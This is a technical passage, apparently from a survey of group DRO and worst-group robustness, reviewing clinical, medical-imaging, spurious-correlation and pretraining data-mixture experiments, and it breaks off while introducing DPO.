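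Part of the explanation is that groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. At Stanford, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave every patient their age group's death rate as the prediction would have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.037 in the younger group and 0.170 in the older one. Group DRO would shift weight towards the older group, even if the model used the available information equally well for both. Pfohl and colleagues found that the groups' losses mostly followed their death rates and had little relation to their AUC or calibration error. Excess risk is meant to solve this problem, and the version of DRO that subtracts the effect of the outcome rate is a simple attempt at it. That version did the least damage across age groups but still didn't beat pooled ERM, so outcome rates can't be the whole explanation.

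Noise is another part of the explanation. The mortality model's AUC for the oldest patients was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.75. There were more than 35,000 of these patients, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause. More plausibly, the records available at admission don't contain enough information to predict which of them will die, and reweighting can't add that information.

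For other groups, small numbers make it hard to tell whether a method worked. The youngest group, aged 18 to 29, also had an AUC of 0.73, but its interval was 0.64 to 0.80. About 170 of these patients died, so the quarter of the data held out for testing has roughly 42 deaths. A real improvement of several hundredths in AUC could easily go undetected.

The comparison also put DRO at some disadvantage. Pfohl and colleagues kept the learning rate, network size and dropout (a form of regularization) that had worked best for pooled ERM, and tuned only the DRO-specific settings and the sampling and stopping rules. But Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs much stronger regularization than ERM. The result is good evidence that adding DRO to an existing clinical model is unlikely to help, but weaker evidence about DRO with all its settings retuned.

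### Medical images and demographic groups

Comparisons on medical images gave similar results. For *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained over 7,000 models with 11 algorithms on ten datasets, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. They ranked the algorithms on every combination of dataset and patient attribute, then tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. No algorithm, including group DRO, was significantly better than ERM, either on similar data or on images from a different source. This rules out a large and consistent advantage, but it doesn't prove that the methods are equivalent, since some of the datasets are tiny (one has 110 scans) and ranks don't show the size of a gain.

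The method of model selection made a clearer difference. Zong and colleagues considered only the ERM models for which no other candidate did better for one group without doing worse for another, and chose the one with the highest worst-group AUC. This rule ranked significantly higher on worst-group AUC than choosing by overall performance, with no significant loss in overall AUC.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared worst-group methods, including group DRO, with ERM trained on equal numbers from each group. None of the methods significantly outperformed ERM on this balanced data. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and earlier evaluations had found it surprisingly inaccurate at recognising reports with no abnormal finding. A group with a high measured error rate may therefore have worse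 labels rather than worse predictions.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) followed these studies with *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which put more effort into tuning. They used over 10,000 GPU-hours on seven image datasets and searched for the best settings separately for each method and dataset. Group DRO's worst-group score was below ERM's on five datasets, by at most 1.1 points, and above it on two. The most reliable method was RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and ignores groups. Its worst-group score matched ERM's on one dataset and exceeded it on the other six.

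Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but few did so on the datasets with demographic groups. Tan, Hu and Zhang conclude that spurious correlations may be easier to correct than demographic gaps, and advise against relying on Waterbirds in fairness research. They also use broader groups than those in earlier sections, comparing accuracy on Waterbirds across the two backgrounds instead of the four combinations of bird and background. A small gap between backgrounds can therefore hide a serious failure in one of the four original groups. For example, a model that labels 97% of landbirds on land correctly but only 40% of waterbirds on land would still score about 84% on land backgrounds, because only 22% of the test birds are waterbirds.

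### Breadth and tuning

A single benchmark can show that a method works under the conditions it was designed for, but only a comparison across datasets can show how often those conditions occur. Such comparisons also show whether a high average comes from many small gains or, as with CheXpert, one very large one, and they reveal results that depend on the validation set. In the study by Tan, Hu and Zhang, DFR improved accuracy for both groups on the validation data of all seven datasets, but on the test data of only two.

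Broad comparisons leave less tuning for each method. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm on each dataset, as did Tan, Sheng and colleagues. If a method works well in 10% of the combinations, 16 tries have an 81% chance of finding at least one of them. If it works well in 5%, the chance falls to 56%. The same budget therefore favours methods that tolerate a wide range of settings. This puts group DRO at a disadvantage because it needs unusually strong regularization.

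Practitioners can also try only a limited number of settings, so a method that succeeds only after a long search is less useful to them. But these studies found that group DRO rarely beats ERM in the settings they searched, which doesn't show how well the best possible group DRO model would perform.

### Levelling down

Gaps between groups can narrow without making anyone better off. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% in group A and 2% in group B. Raising B's rate to 10% would satisfy a rule that demands equal error rates, but it would do nothing for A. Moral philosophers call this levelling down, and they object that someone who values only equality would have to prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where people are better off but unequal. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies this objection to algorithms.

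Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues trained chest X-ray models with three penalties meant to equalise error rates between groups. As they raised the penalties, the gaps closed, but no group improved on any measure, and performance fell substantially for all groups. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) cites a similar result by Zietlow and colleagues on natural images as a warning against applying such methods blindly.

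An egalitarian can answer that equality is better in one respect without being better overall. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* notes that the philosopher Campbell Brown has asked those who press the objection to explain what "better in a respect" means. Whichever side is right about the value of equality, extra misdiagnoses by a medical classifier in group B don't help anyone in group A.

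Minimax objectives such as group DRO don't require equal error rates across groups. For example, three models might have error rates of (10%, 2%), (10%, 10%) and (12%, 12%) in groups A and B. Under an equality rule, either of the last two models ranks above the first. Under a minimax rule, the third model ranks last because its worst error is higher, and the other two tie. Breaking the tie by lower average error selects the first. With that tie-break, a minimax rule never selects a model that makes one group worse off without benefiting another.

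The reply has two weaknesses. First, a minimax rule can still impose a large loss on one group for a small gain in another, as in the earlier example of unavoidable error, where one group lost 22 points so that the other could gain one. This isn't strictly levelling down, because one group gains, but many people would object to it for the same reason. Second, the reply depends on training improving the worst group's results on new cases. In the comparison by Tan, Hu and Zhang, the selected group DRO model had slightly lower test performance than ERM for both groups on five of the seven datasets.

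One way to exclude such outcomes is a no-harm condition. It accepts a model h only if its risk R in every group a is no higher than that of a well-tuned ERM model:

$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_{\text{ERM}}) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a related rule that combines equality with a baseline for each group, so that equalising can't make the better-off group worse off. This no-harm condition forbids any trade-off between groups, including those most people would accept. For example, it would reject a model that cut one group's error rate from 40% to 20% if another group's rose from 2.0% to 2.1%.

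Zong and colleagues suggest that the goal should depend on how a model is used. In diagnosis, a correct result for one patient takes nothing from another, so they favour raising the worst group's performance as far as possible. When a hospital allocates a limited number of intensive-care beds, giving a bed to one patient denies it to another, so the case for equal performance across groups is stronger.

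### Collecting data for weak groups

If reweighting existing data seldom helps, the alternative is to change the data. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more examples from groups on which the model performs poorly, or recording additional information that makes their outcomes easier to predict. Both cost money, so it matters which groups would benefit.

*Representation Matters* (2021) derives how to divide a fixed number of training examples between groups. If the groups are equally hard to learn, the best share for group g is

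$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{\gamma_g^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_{h} \gamma_h^{1/(p+1)}}$$

where γ_g is the group's share of the population and p describes how quickly error falls as a group's data increase. With p = 1, doubling a group's examples halves the part of its error that more data can remove. A group that makes up 1% of the population should then supply about 9% of the training data. The formula minimises *average* error over the population, so collecting extra data from a small group can make sense even for someone who doesn't care about the worst case. The first examples from a group that the model has barely seen are worth more than another thousand from a group it knows well.

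Training on more examples from a group doesn't always make a model more accurate for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that already had some training, using sets of constant size and varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A model that detects fluid around the lung on chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on none from that source.

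The usual reasons for collecting more data, that a group is rare in the original training data or that the model does worst on it, did not predict which groups would benefit. Some groups of each kind gained nothing. Alloula and colleagues found that the model's internal representations were a better predictor. If the model represents two groups similarly, what it learns from one carries over to the other and their proportions hardly matter, but if the representations are far apart, each group needs its own examples. They prove that when only the last layer is retrained, the groups' proportions have little effect if the representations of groups with the same label are close together.

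This result is also relevant to group DRO, because raising a group's weight is similar to adding copies of its examples. If the model represents a group like the others, there is little reason to expect either to help. A team can measure how separate the groups' representations are before paying for new data, but it needs some labelled examples from each group.

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for choosing which examples to add next. The method first estimates how easily a model can distinguish the label and the misleading attribute. It then uses a simplified mathematical model of the features to predict accuracy for any mix of groups, and changes the mix in the direction that raises predicted accuracy fastest, which is often not towards equal groups. They trained models on 343 mixes for each of four datasets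 and found many unequal mixes that performed about as well as the balanced one, and sometimes better.

In one example based on Waterbirds, duplicating images until the groups were equal gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6% and an average accuracy across the four groups of 76.8%. Duplicating images to reach the mix that the method recommended raised these to 54.1% and 82.1%. Pan and colleagues chose the starting mix because their theory predicted a large difference there, so the example shows a possible gain rather than a typical one. The main analysis covers only binary labels with a single binary attribute. A hospital with several age bands, ethnic groups and diagnoses would have many more proportions to set, and often too few patients in the rarest combinations to estimate what the method needs.

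## Experiments with missing or unreliable group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which means annotating 162,770 photographs for a dataset the size of CelebA. Many methods are described as working without group labels, but they often still need them for part of the process.

Group DRO uses group labels in training to compute each group's loss. Teams also use group labels in validation data to choose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy, and they need labels in test data to measure the final model's worst-group accuracy. A method that needs no group labels in training may still depend on them for model selection.

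Class labels can reduce the annotation needed for testing. At the Waterbirds training proportions, a random sample would need about 8,600 images to include 100 waterbirds on land. If the team already knows which images show waterbirds, annotators only have to check the backgrounds of about 2,000 waterbird images.

### Balancing the data

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with two ways of balancing data. Subsampling discards examples at random until every class, or every group, is the same size as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws them with unequal probabilities, so that batches contain, on average, equal numbers from each class or group. They also tested Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second model with extra copies of the examples that a first model got wrong.

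For each method and task, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group test accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
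| Reweighted classes | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampled classes | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampled groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three tasks, subsampling groups averages 82.2%, while group DRO and reweighting groups both average 81.3%. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling to equal groups leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this loss of information outweighs the benefit of removing a mild shortcut. Group DRO can penalise the shortcut without removing it completely.

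ERM performs much better in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues than in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks from 28 points to less than two on Waterbirds, and from 41 points to seven on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, which probably explains much of the change. Part of group DRO's advantage in earlier work may therefore have come from poorly tuned ERM.

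Balancing classes amounts to using very coarse groups. Reweighting classes scores only 2.2 points lower on average than reweighting the true groups, but subsampling classes does worse than ERM. On Waterbirds, subsampling classes keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and discards about 70% of the 3,682 landbirds. This reduces the rare landbirds on water from 184 to about 56 but leaves the spurious correlation intact, since about 95% of each class still appears on its usual background.

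### Choosing a model without group labels

Every score in the table depends on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by between 10.4 points (subsampled groups) and 24.4 points (subsampled classes). Group DRO fell to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached when chosen with group labels. JTT fell to 54.4%, below the 57.9% that ERM reached when it was also chosen by average accuracy.

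Group labels in the training data made less difference. With group-labelled validation data, the best method that used no group labels in training was only 4.3 points behind group DRO. Validation sets are also usually much smaller than training sets, so a team that can afford to annotate only some of its data should start with the validation set. However, average accuracy is an unusually poor rule for selecting models, and on many datasets the worst-class rule that Yang and colleagues tested avoids much of the loss.

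### Why discarding examples can help

Subsampling to equal groups leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, less than 5%, but still gives the best Waterbirds score in the comparison. A pass over the data takes a median of five minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Subsampling also depends less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, scores fell by 1.5 points with subsampled groups, 10.3 with group DRO and 12.0 with reweighted groups.

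The difference is consistent with the earlier result that reweighting doesn't change the final boundary of a linear model that fits all its training data. That boundary depends only on the nearest examples, so subsampling can move it by discarding some of them. Early stopping makes reweighting more like subsampling, since a short run draws the rare examples many times but uses only part of the large groups.

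Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, worked out when this movement is an improvement. In their simplest case, each example is a single number and the two classes have the same distribution around different centres. The trained threshold lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values, so the larger class pushes the threshold towards the smaller class.

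Suppose the classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the larger class has 10,000 examples centred on −4 while the smaller has 100 centred on 4. On average, the highest example in the larger class is 3.85 above its centre, and the lowest in the smaller class is 2.51 below its centre. The threshold midway between these two examples therefore lies at about 0.67 instead of 0. This gives the smaller class an error rate of about 0.043%, roughly 14 times the rate with a threshold at 0. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples puts the threshold back at 0 on average.

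Subsampling doesn't help if the distributions have hard limits. If values are spread evenly within one unit of each centre, 100 examples nearly reach the edge, so the extra 9,900 move the threshold by only about 0.01. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal groups, where the imbalance tilts the boundary towards the shortcut instead of shifting it. Their theory covers linear classifiers that separate the training data perfectly, so it explains how discarding data can help a deep network but doesn't predict when it will.

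### Guessing the groups from a first model

Balancing by group still requires group labels in training, and several methods try to infer them. These methods usually start by training an ordinary ERM model, on the assumption that it learns the shortcut before the real task. If so, its early behaviour should show which examples the shortcut fits.

JTT applies this idea most directly. It stops training the first model early, before the model fits every example, and adds copies of the training examples that the model still misclassifies to the data for a second model. If the first model relied only on the background in Waterbirds, it would misclassify exactly the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds.

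JTT also breaks down when labels are wrong. Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random. A model that used only the background would misclassify about 4.5% of the training images because of an unusual background and another 9.5% because of a wrong label, so about two-thirds of the examples that JTT copied would be mislabeled.

Two other methods use more information than whether the first model was right. SPARE clusters the examples in each class by the model's outputs after a few passes over the data, then samples equally from the clusters. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) chooses groups that maximize how much rescaling the first model's outputs would change the loss within a group, then runs group DRO on those groups. The reasoning is that a model relying on a shortcut would do better if it were more confident where the shortcut works and less confident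 where it fails.

### Shortcuts that a model learns late

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested what happens when a model takes longer to learn the shortcut. Their SpuCoSun images show four kinds of place, each usually containing one kind of object, such as sports equipment in recreational places. In the fast version, the equipment is always a golf ball, but in the slow version it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball. The network takes longer to learn the more varied objects, though it still learns them before the places.

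The table gives worst-group accuracy on both versions and four other datasets. UrbanCars has more than one shortcut, and SpuCoAnimals contains images of birds and dogs on typical or atypical backgrounds. Group balancing, which draws equal numbers of examples from each group in every batch, and group DRO both use the true group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun, fast | SpuCoSun, slow |
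|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

When the shortcut is slow to learn, JTT loses 7.7 points and SPARE loses 4.1. Joshi and colleagues traced these losses to group inference, which assigns more of the rare examples to the majority. By the time the first model has learned the shortcut, it has also learned something about the places, so its outputs no longer separate the groups cleanly.

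The finding is less general than Joshi and colleagues suggest. In the slow version, EIIL scores slightly higher than in the fast one and just above group DRO with true labels. But it trails group balancing by four points, having matched it in the fast version. The evidence against inferring groups from a shortcut learned late is therefore strong for JTT, moderate for SPARE and weak for EIIL.

Guessed groups can work very well when the shortcut is easy to learn. SPARE has the highest Waterbirds score in the table, ahead of both methods that use the true groups. On average, SPARE closes about 85% of the gap between ERM and group balancing, and JTT closes about half. These averages cover the five datasets and count only the slow version of SpuCoSun.

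Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for every method using validation data with group labels. Within the search ranges, the worst settings gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings. On UrbanCars, careful selection raised accuracy by an average of 23 points over earlier published results for the same methods. A team that has group labels for validation but not for training can achieve these scores, while a team with no group labels should expect lower ones.

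Model selection also takes a lot of computing time for these methods because each candidate setting requires inferring groups and then training another model. Joshi and colleagues propose checking the inferred groups directly against a labelled validation set, which they found took about one-hundredth of the computing time. The accuracy of the inferred groups correlated well with final worst-group accuracy, though less closely for SPARE. This check still requires the validation labels.

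### Partial and uncertain labels

If someone knows which attribute matters, a small labelled sample can teach a classifier to recognise it in the remaining data. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use the classifier's probabilities instead of forcing each example into one group. A landbird in front of both a lake and a forest might count as 0.6 of a landbird on water and 0.4 of a landbird on land. Their version of group DRO minimises

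$$\max_{g} \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ig}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ig}$$

where p_ig is the estimated probability that example i belongs to group g. If every probability is 0 or 1, this becomes group DRO with its usual adjustment for group size.

With group labels on the validation set only, the method reached worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. Group DRO, which also used labels on all the training data, reached 90.7% and 88.7%. These differences are too small to show that soft labels are better than true hard ones, but the results show that estimated groups can replace full annotation of the training set.

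Group labels on only 5% of the validation data, about 60 images for Waterbirds, were enough to score 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. The Waterbirds classifier only has to tell land from water, which it can learn from images of any bird, so it doesn't need many examples of the rarest combination of bird and background.

On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% with the full labelled validation set to 76.0% with 5% of it. With 10%, JTT did as well as with the full set. Since JTT uses these labels only for model selection, the drop at 5% must come from choosing worse settings. The 5% sample has 60 images, and at the full set's proportions about seven of them would be waterbirds on land.

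A classifier for the attribute helps only if the team has chosen the right attribute. Labelling the backgrounds of sixty images would not reveal a second shortcut, such as a difference in image quality between photographs of waterbirds and landbirds.

### Whether the data alone can identify the groups

No algorithm can always recover the groups without an outside assumption, however much data it has. Suppose each of 100 images shows a coloured shape, and both shape and colour match the label in 90 of them. In five images only the shape matches, and in the other five only the colour does. If the task is to recognise shapes, the first five are rare examples where the colour shortcut fails, and the other five have wrong labels. If the task is to recognise colours, the first five have wrong labels, and the other five are rare examples where the shape shortcut fails. The images and labels are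 identical in both cases, so they cannot determine which five should get more weight.

Methods that infer groups often assume that the simpler feature is the spurious one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, point out that this assumption fails on coloured digits when the task is to name the colour instead of the digit. They assume instead that a harmful shortcut is stronger in the model's features than the real signal, whichever is simpler.

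Under this assumption, they can prove when groups are recoverable. In their mathematical model, the label y is −1 or 1, and a spurious attribute a equals y with probability ρ, which is above one half. The features are y itself, the attribute multiplied by a strength B, and random noise. An example with a = −y belongs to the minority. It lies nearer the average of the opposite class than that of its own class exactly when

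$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

If the inequality holds, comparing distances to the two averages identifies every minority example without any group labels. B has to exceed only about 1.05 when the shortcut fits 95% of the data, as in Waterbirds, but about 2.24 when it fits 60%. If the shortcut is weaker than that, every example is closer to its own class's average, so the comparison identifies no minority examples, even though a classifier might still use the shortcut.

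Recovery is easier in this model than in practice because the real signal is the same for every member of a class. In real data, a blurred or unusual waterbird may also lie closer to the average landbird. Wrong labels are a particular problem because, even in this model, a few majority examples with flipped labels would lie nearer the opposite class, and the method would count them as minority examples.

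Li and colleagues use the recovered groups to estimate what each class would look like without the shortcut. They then learn a simple transformation that moves the features towards that estimate and retrain the final classifier. Across four image and text tasks and one medical dataset, they report an average improvement of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ERM. A team with no group labels must also choose settings, such as the strength of the penalty on the transformation, without those labels, so the relevant test is whether the improvement holds in that case.

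### Scarce data and mistaken groups

The benchmarks discussed so far have enough validation examples to make group labels useful. Delzer and Bender tested a harder case, with 800 training images, 200 validation images and a shortcut that fits 98% of at least one class. Each minority group had only eight training and two validation images. They built eight such datasets from synthetic squares, celebrity photographs and tissue slides, and added a naturally skewed set of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles.

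The methods were first given the true group labels. Averaged over the nine datasets, worst-group accuracy was 22.3% for the original ERM models, 35.8% after last-layer retraining (DFR) and 48.4% after group DRO. Group DRO's results varied widely across datasets. It raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% on tissue slides with one minority group, but lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% on smiling faces with two minority groups.

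The setup put both methods at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to ERM models that had usually already fitted their training data perfectly, which left little loss to reduce. They used training images for DFR instead of the recommended held-out data, so the last layer often had nothing to learn from them.

Delzer and Bender then replaced the true labels with estimates from spectral relevance analysis. This technique makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the model's answer, then clusters similar heatmaps. Ideally, one cluster contains images where the model used the shortcut and another contains those where it didn't. On four of the nine datasets, they couldn't obtain usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to outline the clusters by hand.

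The table gives worst-group accuracy on the other five. It also includes counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses no group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR, true labels | DFR, estimated labels | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, estimated labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 1.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 88.3% |
| Squares, one minority group | 12.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 78.0% |
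| Smiling faces, two minority groups | 7.3% | 34.1% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| Tissue slides, one minority group | 42.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 75.6% | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 59.3% | 66.7% |

On the squares, the estimated labels were almost perfect and made little difference. On the tissue slides, only 65% to 71% of the labels were right in two of the four groups, and group DRO did 37 points worse than with the true labels. On the smiling faces, only 20% of the images in one estimated minority group belonged there, yet group DRO did 36 points better than with the true labels.

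Bad group labels are unlikely to be better than good ones, and Delzer and Bender attribute results where they seem better to model selection. With two validation images from a minority group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender chose models by the average accuracy of the four groups, which a single minority image could change by 12.5 points. A model with 50% accuracy on the minority group has a 25% chance of getting both images right, while one with 90% accuracy has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong.

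They also tested RR-ClArC, which penalises a model for responding to the shortcut, and its results show that errors in the validation labels can matter more than errors in the training labels. On the smiling faces, its worst-group accuracy was 12.6% with estimated labels and 32.6% with true labels. Yet one of the 20 candidates with the best validation scores had an average accuracy across the groups that nearly matched the result with true labels. Training had produced a good model, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a different one.

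Estimated groups can also reflect the wrong attribute. On some of the tissue slides, the clusters followed a black bar across a few images instead of the colour difference between hospitals. In photographs of blond and dark-haired people, they followed background colour instead of gender. These may have been real shortcuts in such small samples, but correcting for them would not have protected the groups the researchers were measuring.

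CFKD used no group labels in training or model selection, yet its worst-group accuracy, averaged over all nine datasets, was 63.4%, the highest in the comparison where the other methods used true group labels. CFKD alters each image until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. For example, if a watermark has become bolder but the person still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. It selects models by the proportion of alterations that do change the correct label.

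The teacher supplies the outside information that group labels would otherwise provide. Delzer and Bender used a second network trained on balanced data as the teacher, but a team facing this problem wouldn't have such data. A human expert could replace this network without knowing the shortcut in advance, but would have to make 4,000 judgements for a dataset of 1,000 images with four altered versions of each.

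## Experiments in language-model training

In language-model training, group labels are often already available. Documents can be grouped by source, opinion-survey respondents by where they live, and problems by how often the model solves them. Researchers have tried worst-group training with each kind of group, but they have mostly judged the results by average scores, so it is often unclear whether performance on the worst group improved.

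### Choosing a pretraining mixture

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from many sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Developers have to decide how much of each source to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, made this choice with group DRO:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, treating each source as a group.
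3. Average the group weights over the whole run and use them as the mixture for training a large model in the ordinary way.

The proxy's objective compares its loss on each source with the reference model's loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \big[ L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \big]$$

Here L_i is the average loss per token on source i, and the weights α_i add up to 1. This is the excess-risk objective, with the reference model's loss in place of the lowest achievable loss. When Xie and colleagues used the proxy's loss without subtracting the reference model's loss, the final model's accuracy improved less.

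The main experiment in the DoReMi paper used the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. It used two models with 280 million parameters to set the mixture of sources for training a model with 8 billion. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while that of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture. It matched the final accuracy of the model trained on the default mixture after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

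The loss fell on all 22 sources. The highest loss on any source dropped from 1.71 to 1.46 and the average from 1.64 to 1.40, so the new mixture barely narrowed the gap between the worst source and the average.

The proxy is the only model in this procedure that group DRO trains directly, and it did not do especially well. The table gives the loss on the worst source when all the models are the same size:

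| Model size | Default mixture | Group DRO proxy | Ordinary training on the learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

At 1 billion parameters, the proxy did worse than the default model on every source. The proxy multiplies each source's loss by its weight, whereas the final model draws more or fewer examples from the source. Xie and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the proxy's worse performance. The results therefore support using group DRO to choose data more than using it to train the final model.

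A larger proxy, with 1 billion parameters, gave the most extra weight to a different collection of web text, and its mixture improved the 8-billion-parameter model less than the smaller proxy's did.

### Later comparisons of mixtures

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi with giving every source an equal share of the training data. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. DoReMi lowered the average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three combinations. It raised perplexity by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three, where equal shares had given values between 26 and 42.

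Their explanation is that DoReMi's weight update implicitly assumes that training on a source reduces the loss only on that source, whereas training on web pages, for example, can also improve predictions on Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues measured how training on one source affected the loss on others. Methods whose assumptions were closer to these measurements tended to do better relative to equal shares.

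The comparison is not quite fair to DoReMi, which aims to reduce the worst excess loss, not the average. DoReMi could have helped the worst source while doing worse on average, and average perplexity would not show that improvement.

A larger comparison, *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025), also favoured a simple rule. It tested nine baselines, including three versions of DoReMi, on models with 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax ranked first among the baselines, both when data were plentiful and in a simulated shortage. It divides training as evenly as possible between sources but limits how often it repeats any of them. If no repeats are allowed, for example, a Wikipedia collection of 3.7 billion tokens can supply at most 3.7% of a 100-billion-token budget. UniMax needs only the size of each source and no extra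 training runs. The ranking averaged results over coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge, so it too does not show which method had the best worst-case result.

Some later results suggest that DoReMi can favour sources that are already well represented. *DataFlex* (2026) compares it with a method that adjusts the mixture during training. DoReMi had the lowest overall loss in the smaller of two experiments, but it did best on the two largest sources, both web text, while the other method did best on books, arXiv papers and a question-and-answer site. This is probably because DoReMi compares its loss on each source with that of a reference model. If the reference model learned a small source badly, its loss on that source is easy to match, so the source gets little extra weight.

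*DataFlex* also reports gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but these are weak evidence because the best scores were about 26%, and guessing among the four options gives 25%.

The learned weights can also become very concentrated. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment with eight types of mathematics question, in which DoReMi put 61% of the weight on one type and a combined 14% on the five types with the least weight.

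Much recent work chooses data mixtures by prediction instead of solving a worst-case game. *LinMix* (2026) describes the usual procedure as training many small models on different mixtures and using their performance to predict the best mixture for the large model. This procedure optimizes performance on downstream tasks and does not specifically protect the source where the model does worst.

### Preferences of different populations

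After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on pairs of answers, each with a label for the one a person preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with the loss

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The model's probabilities are π, and π_ref gives the probabilities before this fine-tuning. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. At the start h is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

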